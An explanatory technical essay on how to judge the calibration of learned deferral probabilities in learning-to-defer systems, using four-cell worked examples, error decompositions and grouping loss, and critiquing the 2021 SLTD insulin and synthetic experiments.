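# Calibration of learned deferral probabilities: accurate over time, inaccurate over states

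## What a deferral probability is and what it means for it to be calibrated

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning concerned with systems that share decisions with a human expert. The system handles most cases alone and hands over those the human is likely to decide better. On an online forum, for instance, a classifier can flag the obvious messages and pass the ambiguous ones to a moderator. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) surveys such arrangements and describes an orchestrator that assigns each case to either the human or the machine, and whichever receives the case decides it alone.

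The deferral probability is an estimate of how likely it is that handing over a case would help, which the orchestrator needs to assign cases well. It is calibrated if, among cases given a probability of 30%, handing over turns out better about three times in ten. Because calibration is measured over groups of cases, the same estimates can be right for one way of grouping them and wrong for another. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, reported deferral probabilities that followed the true ones well over time but less well over the situations a patient could be in.

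### A system that can call a clinician

Joshi and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where a system adjusts the insulin of a person with type 1 diabetes and can call a clinician. In a later version of the paper, they divided blood glucose into 13 ranges and a day into 15-minute intervals. Each glucose range is a *state*, the description of the situation available to the system. The state doesn't include a skipped lunch, though a clinician might ask about one. Each interval is a *time step*, and the 96 steps of one day make up an *episode*. One state at one time step, such as glucose between 87.8 and 116.9 mg/dL at the twentieth interval, is a *cell*. There are 13 × 96 = 1,248 cells.

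A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Here, each action is one of 25 dose combinations. The machine and the expert each have their own policy. *Deferral* means that the expert's policy chooses the action for one step, after which the machine may take back control.

In a sequential system like this one, the deferral probability is about the event "handing over now would turn out better". Joshi and colleagues compute it by simulation. They do not know exactly how the patient's body responds to insulin, so they draw 200 plausible models of it from what the data allow. Then they work backwards from the last step of the episode. For each cell, and in each model, they compare the value of letting the machine carry on with the value of deferring, where *value* means the expected total of future rewards. They subtract a fixed cost $c$ from the value of deferring, so that the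 system doesn't call the clinician for trifles. The learned deferral probability is the share of models in which deferring still comes out ahead:

$$p(s,t) = P\big(V_{\text{defer}}(s,t) - c > V_{\text{machine}}(s,t)\big)$$

The system defers when $p(s,t)$ exceeds a *deferral threshold* $\tau$. The choice is between deferring now and carrying on, and the value of carrying on includes the option of deferring later.

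Many systems make a single decision per case, such as diagnosing one scan before moving on to another patient. For these one-step systems, the deferral probability is usually the probability that the expert would answer correctly. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the best rule when all mistakes count equally, which is to defer if the probability that the human is right exceeds the probability of the machine's best answer. The *rejector* makes this comparison, and its threshold varies from case to case because the probability of the machine's best answer does. A clinician who is right 90% of the time should get a scan on which that probability is 60%, but not one on which it is 95%. A high probability that deferring is better is therefore a reason to defer, but a high probability that the expert is right is not enough by itself.

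The learned probability should match the *true deferral probability* $q(s,t)$, which is the share of cases in a cell in which deferring would turn out better. The $p$ in the insulin example is a share of models rather than of cases, so the computation doesn't guarantee that it agrees with $q$. Calibration is the test of whether $p$ can be read as $q$.

### Why the number matters if only a threshold uses it

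A threshold decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. With $\tau = 0.4$, the system treats 0.45 and 0.95 alike, so stating 0.45 when the true probability is 0.95 doesn't change the decision. This might suggest that calibration is unnecessary here.

The best threshold for calling depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and calculating it assumes that the stated probabilities are the true ones. Suppose a needless call has a loss of 1 and a missed call that was needed has a loss of 3. Among cases with probability $p$, calling has an average loss of $1-p$ and staying silent has an average loss of $3p$, so calling is better whenever $p$ is above 0.25. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the same threshold for carrying an umbrella. If the system states 0.2 in cells where the true probability is 0.4, it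 stays silent. Over 100 such cases it misses 40 needed calls, for a total loss of 120, while calling every time would have led to a loss of 60.

Höltgen also works out how much calibration a threshold rule needs. For one fixed threshold, the probabilities only need to add up to the number of events on each side of it. The predicted total cost then equals the total cost people incur. If different hospitals set different thresholds, the probabilities must be right at every stated value, so that among cases given a probability of 30%, for example, the event occurs in 30%.

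One way around this is to find the threshold by trial. Joshi and colleagues tried six values between 0 and 1 and kept the best, which was 0.4 for the insulin simulator. This kind of tuning can correct for an error that is the same everywhere. If every stated probability is 0.1 too low, lowering the threshold by 0.1 corrects the decisions. But tuning can't correct for a system that overstates the probability by 0.2 in one glucose range and understates it by 0.2 in another, because both ranges share the same threshold.

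### Four kinds of calibration

The *visit share* $w(s,t)$ of a cell is the fraction of all decisions that fall in it. The shares sum to 1 and are the weights in every average below. They depend on who has been choosing the doses, because doses change glucose.

*Calibration by score* holds if, for every value $v$ that the system states,

$$\frac{\sum_{(s,t):\,p(s,t)=v} w(s,t)\,q(s,t)}{\sum_{(s,t):\,p(s,t)=v} w(s,t)} = v$$

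In much of the literature, "calibration" without a qualifier means that deferral is better in a fraction $v$ of the cases to which the system gives probability $v$.

*Calibration by time* holds if, for every time step $t$,

$$\sum_s w(s,t)\,p(s,t) = \sum_s w(s,t)\,q(s,t)$$

At each time step, the learned probability averaged over glucose ranges equals the true one averaged in the same way.

*Calibration by state* holds if, for every state $s$,

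$$\sum_t w(s,t)\,p(s,t) = \sum_t w(s,t)\,q(s,t)$$

In each glucose range, the learned probability averaged over the day equals the true one averaged in the same way.

*Calibration by cell* holds if, for every state and time step that occur together,

$$p(s,t) = q(s,t)$$

The learned probability is right for each glucose range at each time of day.

These are one definition applied to different groups. Take any group $G$ of cells and require that

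$$\sum_{(s,t)\in G} w(s,t)\,p(s,t) = \sum_{(s,t)\in G} w(s,t)\,q(s,t)$$

Höltgen defines calibration this way for any finite set of cases, requiring the predictions to add up to the number of events that occur. The kinds of calibration differ only in how the cases are grouped.

| Cases share a group if they have | Groups in the insulin example |
|---|---|
| anything at all in common | 1 |
| the same state | 13 |
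| the same time step | 96 |
| the same stated probability | at most 201 |
| the same state and time step | 1,248 |

There are 201 possible values because a share of the 200 models can only be 0/200, 1/200 and so on up to 200/200. Calibration by cell implies all the other kinds. Calibration by time and calibration by state do not imply each other, and with only 96 equations constraining 1,248 numbers, errors can cancel in many ways.

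Nalisnick and colleagues define the same ladder with a *grouping function*, which assigns every input to a group. At the bottom, all inputs share one group, and at the top, each input has its own. Their main definition is slightly stricter than the one above because it requires the stated probability to equal the group's true average for every input in the group, so it cannot vary within a group. This changes nothing for groups by score or by cell, where the stated probability is already constant, but it matters for groups by time or by state. Under the definition above, a system calibrated by time may state 0.1 for one glucose range and 0.8 for another at the same moment, as long as the average is right.

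### Right on average, and right at every score

The usual summary of how far a system is from calibration by score is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Let $W_v$ be the share of decisions to which the system gives probability $v$, and $\bar q_v$ the fraction of those in which deferral is better. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_v W_v\,\big|\,\bar q_v - v\,\big|$$

With real data few cases have exactly the same score, so analysts pool similar scores into bins. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ cases, with average stated probability $\bar p_b$ and observed frequency $\bar y_b$, the formula becomes

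$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\bar y_b - \bar p_b\,\big|$$

The ECE takes the absolute value of each error before summing, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. Suppose a system states 0.2 in 70% of decisions, where the true probability is 0.25, and 0.6 in the other 30%, where it is 0.5. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.065, but the overall averages, 0.32 stated and 0.325 true, differ by only 0.005. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) defines both measures and calls the smaller figure the expected accuracy error.

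The same distinction applies inside a group. Calibration by state, as defined above, only requires the average probability in each glucose range to be correct. Calibration by score *within* each range is stricter. It requires that, among the cases in a range that get probability $v$, deferral is better in a fraction $v$. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) makes this distinction in work on fairness, where the groups are groups of people, and calls the weaker property accuracy in expectation. The later literature uses *multiaccuracy* for correct averages on every group in a collection and *multicalibration* for the stricter property on every group. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) expresses multicalibration as a small ECE on each group. The stricter property implies the weaker one, because if the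 probabilities are correct at every value of $v$, their average is also correct.

A system's average probability for a glucose range can be right even when every probability it gives in that range is wrong. *Panprediction* (2025) gives a minimal counterexample, adapted here to a single glucose range. Suppose the patient is in that range equally often at two time steps, and deferring never helps at the first and always helps at the second. The system gives a probability of 1 at the first and 0 at the second. Its average for the range is one half, which is exactly how often deferring helps there, but both probabilities are as wrong as they could be.

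Checking more groups does not necessarily help. Casacuberta and colleagues prove this with a construction whose core has three features, each positive or negative with equal chance. The event occurs when at least two of them are positive. The predictor takes the same majority vote but reverses the third feature. If the cases are grouped in any way that ignores the third feature, the average prediction in every group is exactly right. But the event occurs half the time whether the predictor states 1 or 0, so its predictions carry no information about the event. The group averages don't reveal the error because no group depends on the third feature. Similarly, a check by time step alone can miss errors that depend on glucose.

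### Calibrated and still uninformative

A forecaster can be calibrated by score without being accurate. Suppose deferring is better in 12% of all decisions, and the system outputs 0.12 every time. Deferral is then better in 12% of the cases that get 0.12, so the ECE is zero. But the output is useless for choosing when to defer, because the system never calls with a threshold of 0.25 and calls at all 96 steps of the day with a threshold of 0.1. Höltgen makes this point about a weather forecaster who always gives the base rate of rain. Such a forecaster lacks *sharpness*, or refinement, which means giving different probabilities to cases that really do differ.

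A system can be calibrated at every score within each state and still be wrong about particular cases in that state. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues observe that giving every member of a group the group's average satisfies calibration on that group, at the expense of members who differ from the average. Suppose deferring in one glucose range is better in 90% of cases at night and 10% by day, with equally many visits at each time. A system that always outputs 0.5 in that range is calibrated there. With a deferral threshold of 0.4, it calls the clinician on every daytime visit, and nine in ten of those calls bring no benefit.

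*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that a model can ignore part of its input and remain well calibrated, because its probabilities are then correct averages over the cases it fails to tell apart. The remaining error, which comes from differences among those cases, is the *grouping loss*. Researchers can bound it from below but find it hard to bound from above. For example, an insulin system could ignore glucose and output the true average deferral probability for each time step. It would be calibrated at each score and each time step, but it would call the clinician too rarely in any glucose range where the patient needs the clinician more than average throughout the day.

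## A four-cell example: right at every time step, wrong in every state

An extreme form of the pattern that Joshi and colleagues reported can occur with only two states, A and B, and two time steps, early and late, which make four cells. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell has a visit share of 0.25 until the mix of states changes later in the example.

### Errors that cancel between states

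Table 1

| Cell | True probability | Learned probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| A, late | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| B, early | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| B, late | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The error is the learned probability minus the true one, so a positive error means the system overestimates the need to call the clinician.

Early on, the true probability averaged over the two states is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, and the system outputs 0.5. Later the average is (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6, and the system outputs 0.6. The system is therefore perfectly calibrated at each time step. It is also perfectly calibrated by score, with an ECE of zero, because every early case gets 0.5 and every late case gets 0.6, so grouping by score produces the same groups as grouping by time.

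When averaged by state, the learned probabilities are off by 0.25 in both states. In A, the true probability averages 0.3 and the learned one averages 0.55, which is too high. In B, the true average is 0.8 and the learned one is again 0.55, which is too low.

With a deferral threshold of 0.55, the system calls the clinician in both states at the late time step and in neither state at the early one. It should call only in state B, at both time steps. Two of its four decisions are therefore wrong, because it calls unnecessarily in state A at the late step and fails to call in state B at the early step.

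A threshold of 0.55 is right if a needless call has a loss of 0.55 and a missed call has a loss of 0.45. In A late, calling has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, compared with 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 for staying silent. In B early, staying silent has an average loss of 0.36, compared with 0.11 for calling. Over all four cells, the system loses an average of 0.2225 per decision, but would lose 0.1225 if it used the true probabilities.

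Moving the threshold below 0.5 makes the system always call, and moving it above 0.6 makes it never call. Either change raises the loss to 0.2475 per decision. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if a score is calibrated, no rule using the score alone can do better than applying the threshold implied by the losses. Doing better in Table 1 would require a rule that also uses the state.

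### Errors that cancel both ways

A check by state would catch the problem in Table 1. It would not catch the one in Table 2.

Table 2

| Cell | True probability | Learned probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| A, late | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| B, early | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| B, late | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Here patients in A tend to need the clinician early and those in B late. The true probability averages 0.5 at each time step and in each state, and the system outputs 0.5 everywhere. The system is therefore perfectly calibrated by time, by state and by score, yet its output is off by 0.3 in every cell. For any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, two of the four decisions are wrong, because the system treats all four cells alike.

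Deferring tends to help when exactly one of "the state is B" and "it is early" is true, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that any two-by-two table is the sum of an overall level, a separate effect for each factor and some multiple of XOR. "And" and "or", for example, both combine a multiple of XOR with separate effects. When the four cells are equally common, XOR is therefore the only pattern of error that can pass both a check by time and a check by state.

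### The cancellation rule

Write the error in a cell as $e(s,t) = p(s,t) - q(s,t)$. The error at a time step is the visit-weighted sum of the cell errors over states, and the error in a state is the same sum over time steps:

$$E_{\text{time}}(t) = \sum_s w(s,t)\,e(s,t) \qquad\qquad E_{\text{state}}(s) = \sum_t w(s,t)\,e(s,t)$$

Dividing each sum by its group's total visit share gives the group's average error, such as the 0.25 for state A. Calibration by time requires the errors to cancel across states at each time step, while calibration by state requires them to cancel across time steps in each state.

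Even together, the two requirements leave most errors in a large table unconstrained. With $S$ states and $T$ time steps, they amount to $S + T - 1$ independent equations, one fewer than the number of sums, because the time sums and the state sums add up to the same total. That leaves $(S-1)(T-1)$ independent ways for the cells to be wrong. The four-cell tables have one, the XOR pattern. The insulin simulator, with 13 glucose ranges and 96 time steps, has 12 × 95 = 1,140 for its 1,248 cells.

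### Splitting the error into four parts

It would be useful to know how much of the total error each check can detect. The split is simple if the mix of states is the same at every time step, so that each visit share is a product $w(s,t) = a(s)\,b(t)$, where $a(s)$ is the share of the state and $b(t)$ the share of the time step. Equal visit shares are a special case. Define

$$m = \sum_{s,t} w(s,t)\,e(s,t)$$

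$$u(t) = \sum_s a(s)\,e(s,t) - m \qquad\qquad v(s) = \sum_t b(t)\,e(s,t) - m$$

$$r(s,t) = e(s,t) - m - u(t) - v(s)$$

Here $m$ is the overall error, $u(t)$ is what the time step adds to it, and $v(s)$ is what the state adds. The interaction $r(s,t)$ is whatever remains in the cell. The mean squared cell error is then the sum of four parts:

$$\sum_{s,t} w(s,t)\,e(s,t)^2 = m^2 + \sum_t b(t)\,u(t)^2 + \sum_s a(s)\,v(s)^2 + \sum_{s,t} w(s,t)\,r(s,t)^2$$

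| | Overall | Time | State | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | 0.065 |
| Table 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In Table 1, nearly all the error is in the state part. The small interaction arises because the system overstates A by 0.3 early and 0.2 late, each 0.05 from the average of 0.25. Correcting each state by a fixed amount would therefore remove almost all the error in Table 1 but none of the error in Table 2.

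Calibration by time sets the overall and time parts to zero, and calibration by state sets the overall and state parts to zero, but neither constrains the interaction between time and state.

The formula has no cross terms because each part averages to zero against the others. For the time and state parts, the average product is

$$\sum_{s,t} a(s)\,b(t)\,u(t)\,v(s) = \Big(\sum_t b(t)\,u(t)\Big)\Big(\sum_s a(s)\,v(s)\Big) = 0 \times 0$$

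This step needs the visit shares to be products.

### What happens when the mix of states changes

Suppose the system from Table 1 moves to a clinic where 80% of early cases are in B. The true early average becomes 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, while the learned average stays at 0.5. Neither the system nor the effect of deferring in any cell has changed, but the system is no longer calibrated by time. If the late cases still divide evenly, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.09.

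More generally, if a fraction $b$ of early cases are in B, the early error is $0.3 - 0.6b$. It ranges from +0.3 when all early cases are in A to −0.3 when all are in B, and is zero only for an even mix. The calibration in Table 2 also depends on the mix. With 80% of early cases in B, its true early average falls to 0.32. A system stays calibrated by time under every mix only if it is calibrated by cell, because a mix could put all the cases at a time step into a single state.

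The four-part split also no longer holds under the new mix. The visit shares are now 0.1 for A early, 0.4 for B early and 0.25 for each late cell. B is more common early than late, so these shares can't be written as a time share multiplied by a state share. The mean squared cell error is still 0.065, but the parts computed from the new averages by time and by state add up to about 0.078, because some of the error is counted twice. The system understates the probability in B, and most early cases are now in B, so that error appears in both the early average and the average for B.

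Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give a textbook case of the same failure. They split a weighted sum of two correlated normal variables in the usual way. The parts overlap, so their mean squares do not add up to the variance of the sum.

Using the actual visit shares to separate the interaction from the rest partly fixes the problem. Lengerich and colleagues subtract the weighted mean of each row of the interaction table and add it to that row's effect, then do the same for the columns, repeating until every row and column has a weighted mean of zero. For the errors in Table 1 under the new mix, this gives 0.0081 for the overall part, 0.0003 for time, 0.0520 for state and 0.0020 for the interaction. The time part is close to zero, as it should be, because the early error comes from the mix of states. The parts sum to 0.0624, which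 is 0.0026 less than the total. The difference is an overlap between time and state that belongs to neither alone. The overlap can be negative in other examples, and Owen and Prieur warn that a factor's measured importance can then be negative too.

The conditions that Owen and Prieur describe for such a split also require every combination of state and time step to occur, but many never do in a simulation where every episode starts in the same state. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that a split exists under two weaker conditions. One of them excludes cases in which the state and the time step carry the same information. For instance, if a state occurred only at the opening step, no amount of data could separate its effect from that of the opening step.

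### Grouping loss

In Table 1, the system gives a score of 0.5 to early cases in both A and B, although their true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study this hidden variation in *Beyond calibration*. For squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, averaged over scores. The variance is 0.09 at the score 0.5 and 0.04 at the score 0.6, so the grouping loss is 0.065. This equals the mean squared cell error, as it must for any system calibrated by score. In Table 2, the grouping loss is 0.09.

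Grouping loss is one of three terms in the *Brier score*, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if deferring was better and 0 if it was not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

The calibration loss is the mean squared gap between each score and the true frequency at that score. The irreducible loss would remain even if the scores were the true probabilities, because the outcome of a single case would still be uncertain. For Table 1, the sum is 0.245 = 0 + 0.065 + 0.18. Someone who records only scores and outcomes can compute the total and check that the calibration loss is 0, but cannot tell how much of the 0.245 a better system could remove.

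Perez-Lebel and colleagues get a lower bound by dividing the cases at each score into regions and measuring how much the observed frequency varies between them. Dividing Table 1 by state recovers the full 0.065. Dividing Table 2 by state recovers nothing, because deferring helps in half the cases in each state. Dividing it by time also recovers nothing, and only dividing by both recovers the 0.09. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the regions were badly chosen.

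Pooling similar scores distorts the estimate in the other direction. If an analyst puts the scores 0.5 and 0.6 from Table 1 into one bin, the variance within the bin is 0.0675. Of this, 0.0025 comes from the difference between the two scores, and the estimation method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtracts it.

The same researchers looked for grouping loss in real neural networks. They tested 15 image classifiers on photographs and on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on the renditions, even after the researchers calibrated the scores. One calibrated network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others, much like the system in Table 1. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs, which resembled the training data. Similarly, a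 language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics absent from its training but no detectable grouping loss on familiar ones. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models' confidence in their answers.

How much this variation harms decisions depends on where the threshold lies. In their later paper, Perez-Lebel and colleagues bound the avoidable loss at each score. Let $c$ be the true frequency at the score, $G$ the variance of the true probabilities there and $\tau$ the threshold, and scale the losses so that a needless call and a missed call add up to 1. The avoidable loss $R$ satisfies

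$$\max(0,\; G - V) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{G + (c-\tau)^2} - |c-\tau|\Big)$$

where $V$ is $c(\tau - c)$ if $c$ is below the threshold and $(1-c)(c-\tau)$ otherwise. $V$ is the most variance that can be present without causing a single wrong decision. For Table 1 with a threshold of 0.55:

| Score | Variance $G$ | Lower bound | Actual avoidable loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
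| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.075 | 0.078 |

The actual losses are close to the upper bounds and average 0.10, the gap between 0.2225 and 0.1225 found earlier. With a threshold of 0.1, the same variation would cause no loss, because all four true probabilities are above 0.1 and the system would be right to call every time. When the true frequency at a score equals the threshold, $V$ is zero and any hidden variation causes some wrong decisions.

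Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these bounds with six language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, using 11 thresholds. They measured how much decisions improved when they trained the models further instead of only recalibrating the scores. Their estimate of the loss from hidden variation, taken midway between the bounds, explained about half of the variation in this improvement, while the ECE explained at most a tenth.

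## The 2021 experiment that reported the pattern

In September 2021, Joshi and colleagues published a method called *sequential learning-to-defer* (SLTD) and tested it in three simulations. In the simplest one, they found that the learned deferral probabilities were accurate over time but inaccurate over states, which they reported in one sentence of a figure caption.

The researchers designed SLTD for decisions whose harm appears late. A one-step system calls the expert when its next action looks doubtful. But a poor choice of drug may do no visible harm for several steps, and by the time the harm appears, the patient may be hard to help. Joshi and colleagues call a deferral policy *pre-emptive* if it calls the expert as soon as waiting would worsen the long-term outcome. SLTD learns only when to hand over to the expert. The machine's own policy stays fixed because safety rules may forbid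 changing it.

### How SLTD computes the probability

The *dynamics* of an environment are the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. In SLTD they may change during an episode, so the same dose in the same glucose range can have a different effect at noon than at dawn.

SLTD learns the dynamics from records of past episodes in which the expert chose the actions. It keeps a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the models that could have produced the records, with more weight on those that fit them better. When the states are discrete, SLTD can compute the posterior by counting. Suppose there are eight possible next states, and the system starts with a count of 1 for each. The records contain ten cases of one action in state 3 at the fourth time step, and six of them led to state 6. The count for state 6 rises to 7 out of 18, so the average model gives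 a 39% chance of landing there. The probabilities given by models drawn from the posterior vary around that figure, and they vary less as the records accumulate.

The clearest account of the algorithm is in a revised version of the paper, *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022). The algorithm draws models from the posterior, works backwards from the last time step and takes the share of models that favour deferring, as in the insulin example. Each time step has its own posterior, computed only from that step's records, and each sampled model covers the whole episode. Once the algorithm has a probability for every state at one time step, it marks the states above the threshold as ones in which the system defers. It then moves back one step and uses those marks to work out who would act later.

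The researchers run the whole procedure several times on resampled versions of the data.

In a sampled model $M$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows:

$$Q^M_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P^M_t(s' \mid s,a)\,V^M_{t+1}(s')$$

Here $P^M_t$ gives the dynamics of the model, and $V^M_{t+1}$ is the value of following the deferral rule that the algorithm has already worked out for the later steps. The machine and the expert differ only in how often they choose each action now. If $\pi_{\text{machine}}$ and $\pi_{\text{expert}}$ are their policies, then the gain from deferring, before the cost, is

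$$V^M_{\text{defer}}(s,t) - V^M_{\text{machine}}(s,t) = \sum_a \big(\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{machine}}(a \mid s)\big)\,Q^M_t(s,a)$$

Where the two policies agree, the gain is zero and a call is never worth its cost.

The pseudocode in the 2021 paper reverses the inequality. As written, it computes the fraction of models in which the machine does better, so a system that followed it would call the expert where the expert isn't needed. The inequality is correct in the paper's definition and in the 2022 pseudocode. The 2021 results also fit the definition, since the learned probabilities rise where the machine acts badly, so the error is probably only in the printed text.

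### The right answer depends on later deferrals

Because $V^M_{t+1}$ includes later calls to the expert, the right decision at time $t$ depends on what the system will do afterwards. Suppose the machine's next action has a 40% chance of putting the patient in a risky state, while the expert's action has no chance of doing so. From the risky state, the machine would cause harm 50% of the time and the expert 10% of the time. Harm reduces the reward by 6 points, and each call to the expert reduces it by 1.

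If the system would not call the expert from the risky state, carrying on now loses 0.4 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.2 points on average, so calling now is better. If it would call from there, carrying on loses 0.4 × (1 + 0.1 × 6) = 0.64 points on average, so waiting is better. The patient and both policies are the same in the two cases.

Changing the threshold can therefore change the true deferral probability in earlier cells. Anyone checking the calibration of such a system has to fix the later deferral rule first, then test whether the probabilities are accurate under that rule. A system that makes one decision per case does not have this problem.

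### Eight states and a penalty

The 2021 synthetic test has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. Every episode starts in state 0 and moves towards state 7, where it stays. The reward is −5 in state 6 and +1 in every other state. Of the two actions, action 0 lowers the patient's chance of landing in state 6 and action 1 raises it.

Joshi and colleagues built a flaw into the machine's policy by making it take action 1 in states 2, 3 and 4 at times 3 to 8. All 18 of these cells have a reward of +1, so the rewards don't reveal the flaw until the patient reaches state 6. A pre-emptive system should start calling the expert in states 2 to 4 from time 3. The transitions become more random over time and in the higher-numbered states.

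The researchers compared full SLTD with two reduced variants. The *stationary* variant assumes that the dynamics are the same at every time step, so it can pool all the records. The *one-step* variant compares only the immediate rewards of deferring and carrying on.

They plotted the true probabilities and each variant's learned probabilities in two ways, by time step (averaged over states) and by state (averaged over time). Across time steps, full SLTD came closest to the true probabilities, with a high probability of deferral early in the period when the machine acts badly. The stationary variant was not calibrated across time steps in that period. The one-step variant deferred only in state 6, after the harm had happened.

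The researchers described the probabilities over states as "less well calibrated". Despite the errors, full SLTD and the stationary variant both gave the highest probability of deferral to state 4, the state that most needed the expert.

Joshi and colleagues gave two causes for the poorer match over states. One is imperfect estimation of the model, since the records for any one cell are limited. The other is possible bias in the data, since the expert chose the actions and the records may contain little about the effects of the machine's actions. Both are plausible, but the paper does not test them by varying the amount of data or the policy that collected it. Both would also produce errors in individual cells, but neither explains why those errors should cancel better across states than across time.

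### How much the plots can establish

The claim about time is only that full SLTD approximates the true probabilities better than the other two variants do. This does not show how close the approximation is, and Joshi and colleagues did not compute an ECE or any other measure of the gap between learned and true probabilities, over time or over states.

The plots are hard to compare by eye because their scales differ. The vertical axis for the true probabilities ends at 0.30 in the plot over time and at 0.4 in the plot over states, while the axes for the learned probabilities all end at 1.0. A reader can see where a curve rises and which state is highest. But calibration depends on whether the heights of the learned and true curves match, and a learned curve could have the right shape while being twice as high as the true one.

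The researchers also averaged their results over five random seeds, with five resampled datasets for each. In both sets of plots, the average can therefore look right even if one run overestimates the probability in a state and another underestimates it.

The paper also does not give the weights used in the averages. They could be visit shares, or every state and time step could count equally. Because all episodes start in state 0, an equal-weight average over the eight states at the first time step would include seven cells that never occur and have no records. Visit shares would exclude those cells, but the shares depend on who is acting, since a better policy reaches state 6 less often. The same cell errors can cancel under one set of weights and not under another, as happened in the four-cell example when the mix of states changed.

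### Two meanings of "calibrated"

It is also unclear what a true deferral probability is in this work. Joshi and colleagues define it as the probability, under the true dynamics, that the machine's value is lower than the value of deferring. But a value is an expected total reward, which already averages over the chance outcomes for the patient. Once the dynamics are known, each cell has one value for the machine and one for deferring, so the definition, read literally, makes the true probability in every cell either 0 or 1.

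The paper does not explicitly state this interpretation of the definition, but the abstract of an earlier version, *Interpretable learning-to-defer for sequential decision-making*, supports it by describing SLTD as measuring the expected value of deferring now versus later.

On this reading, the true curve over time gives, at each moment, the share of states in which deferring is the better choice. The learned probabilities are "calibrated" over time if their average matches that share. In the usual sense, the true deferral probability $q(s,t)$ is instead a share of individual cases.

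The two meanings can give very different answers for the same cell. Suppose the machine would cause harm in 30% of cases and the expert in 10%, independently, and calling the expert carries no penalty. Deferring has the higher expected value, so the answer by expected values is 1. But deferring turns out better only when the machine would have caused harm and the expert would not, which happens in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of cases. It turns out worse in 7% of cases and makes no difference in the other 66%. The answer in the second sense is therefore 0.27, and a learned probability of 1 would be 0.73 too high.

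SLTD estimates a probability of the first kind. The algorithm averages over chance events within each sampled model before it compares the two values, so only disagreement between models can keep the probability away from 0 and 1. As the data accumulate, the models agree more, and the probability in this cell would approach 1 rather than 0.27. The calculation leaves out most of the uncertainty about a patient. For one sample episode of the synthetic test, Joshi and colleagues found a total variance of 27.00 in the outcome, of which uncertainty about the model contributed only 0.267.

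The literal reading does not fit the plots perfectly. If deferring were better in states 2, 3 and 4 at the same time step, an equal-weight average over the eight states would be 3/8 = 0.375, but the axis ends at 0.30. The average may be weighted by visits, or deferring may be better in fewer cells than the design suggests. The true curves may also have been estimated from simulated outcomes, which would bring them closer to the second meaning.

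### Worse calibration and a higher reward

If calibration over time matters for decisions, the variant with the better curve should earn more reward. Joshi and colleagues measured the average total reward over 1,000 simulated episodes, using the true dynamics:

| | Synthetic | Sepsis | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SLTD | 5.845 | −0.337 | 65.162 |
| Stationary variant | 5.937 | −1.460 | 50.449 |
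| One-step variant | 4.867 | −0.386 | 64.869 |
| Machine alone | 4.879 | −0.831 | 25.801 |

In the synthetic test, the only one with true curves to compare against, the stationary variant scored slightly higher than full SLTD, although its probabilities over time were worse. The difference of 0.092 is about three times its standard error, so chance variation between the simulated episodes is unlikely to explain it.

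Joshi and colleagues explain that the synthetic dynamics change only mildly. The stationary variant loses little by ignoring the change, and it gains by estimating one set of dynamics from all the records. The threshold may also have contributed. They set it for each simulation after looking at the distribution of learned probabilities. A threshold chosen this way can compensate for probabilities that are all too high, so a high reward is weak evidence of calibration.

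In the diabetes simulation, the stationary variant did much worse. The 2021 version used six glucose ranges, and the simulated patient's body gradually changed into another patient's over the day. The machine chose doses at random between time steps 35 and 50, roughly late morning if the day starts at midnight. Full SLTD was more likely to defer early in that period, while the stationary variant became more likely to defer towards the end, after many of the random doses. The one-step variant almost matched full SLTD because random doses also lower the immediate reward. In the synthetic test, where the harm comes later, the one-step variant did no better than the machine alone.

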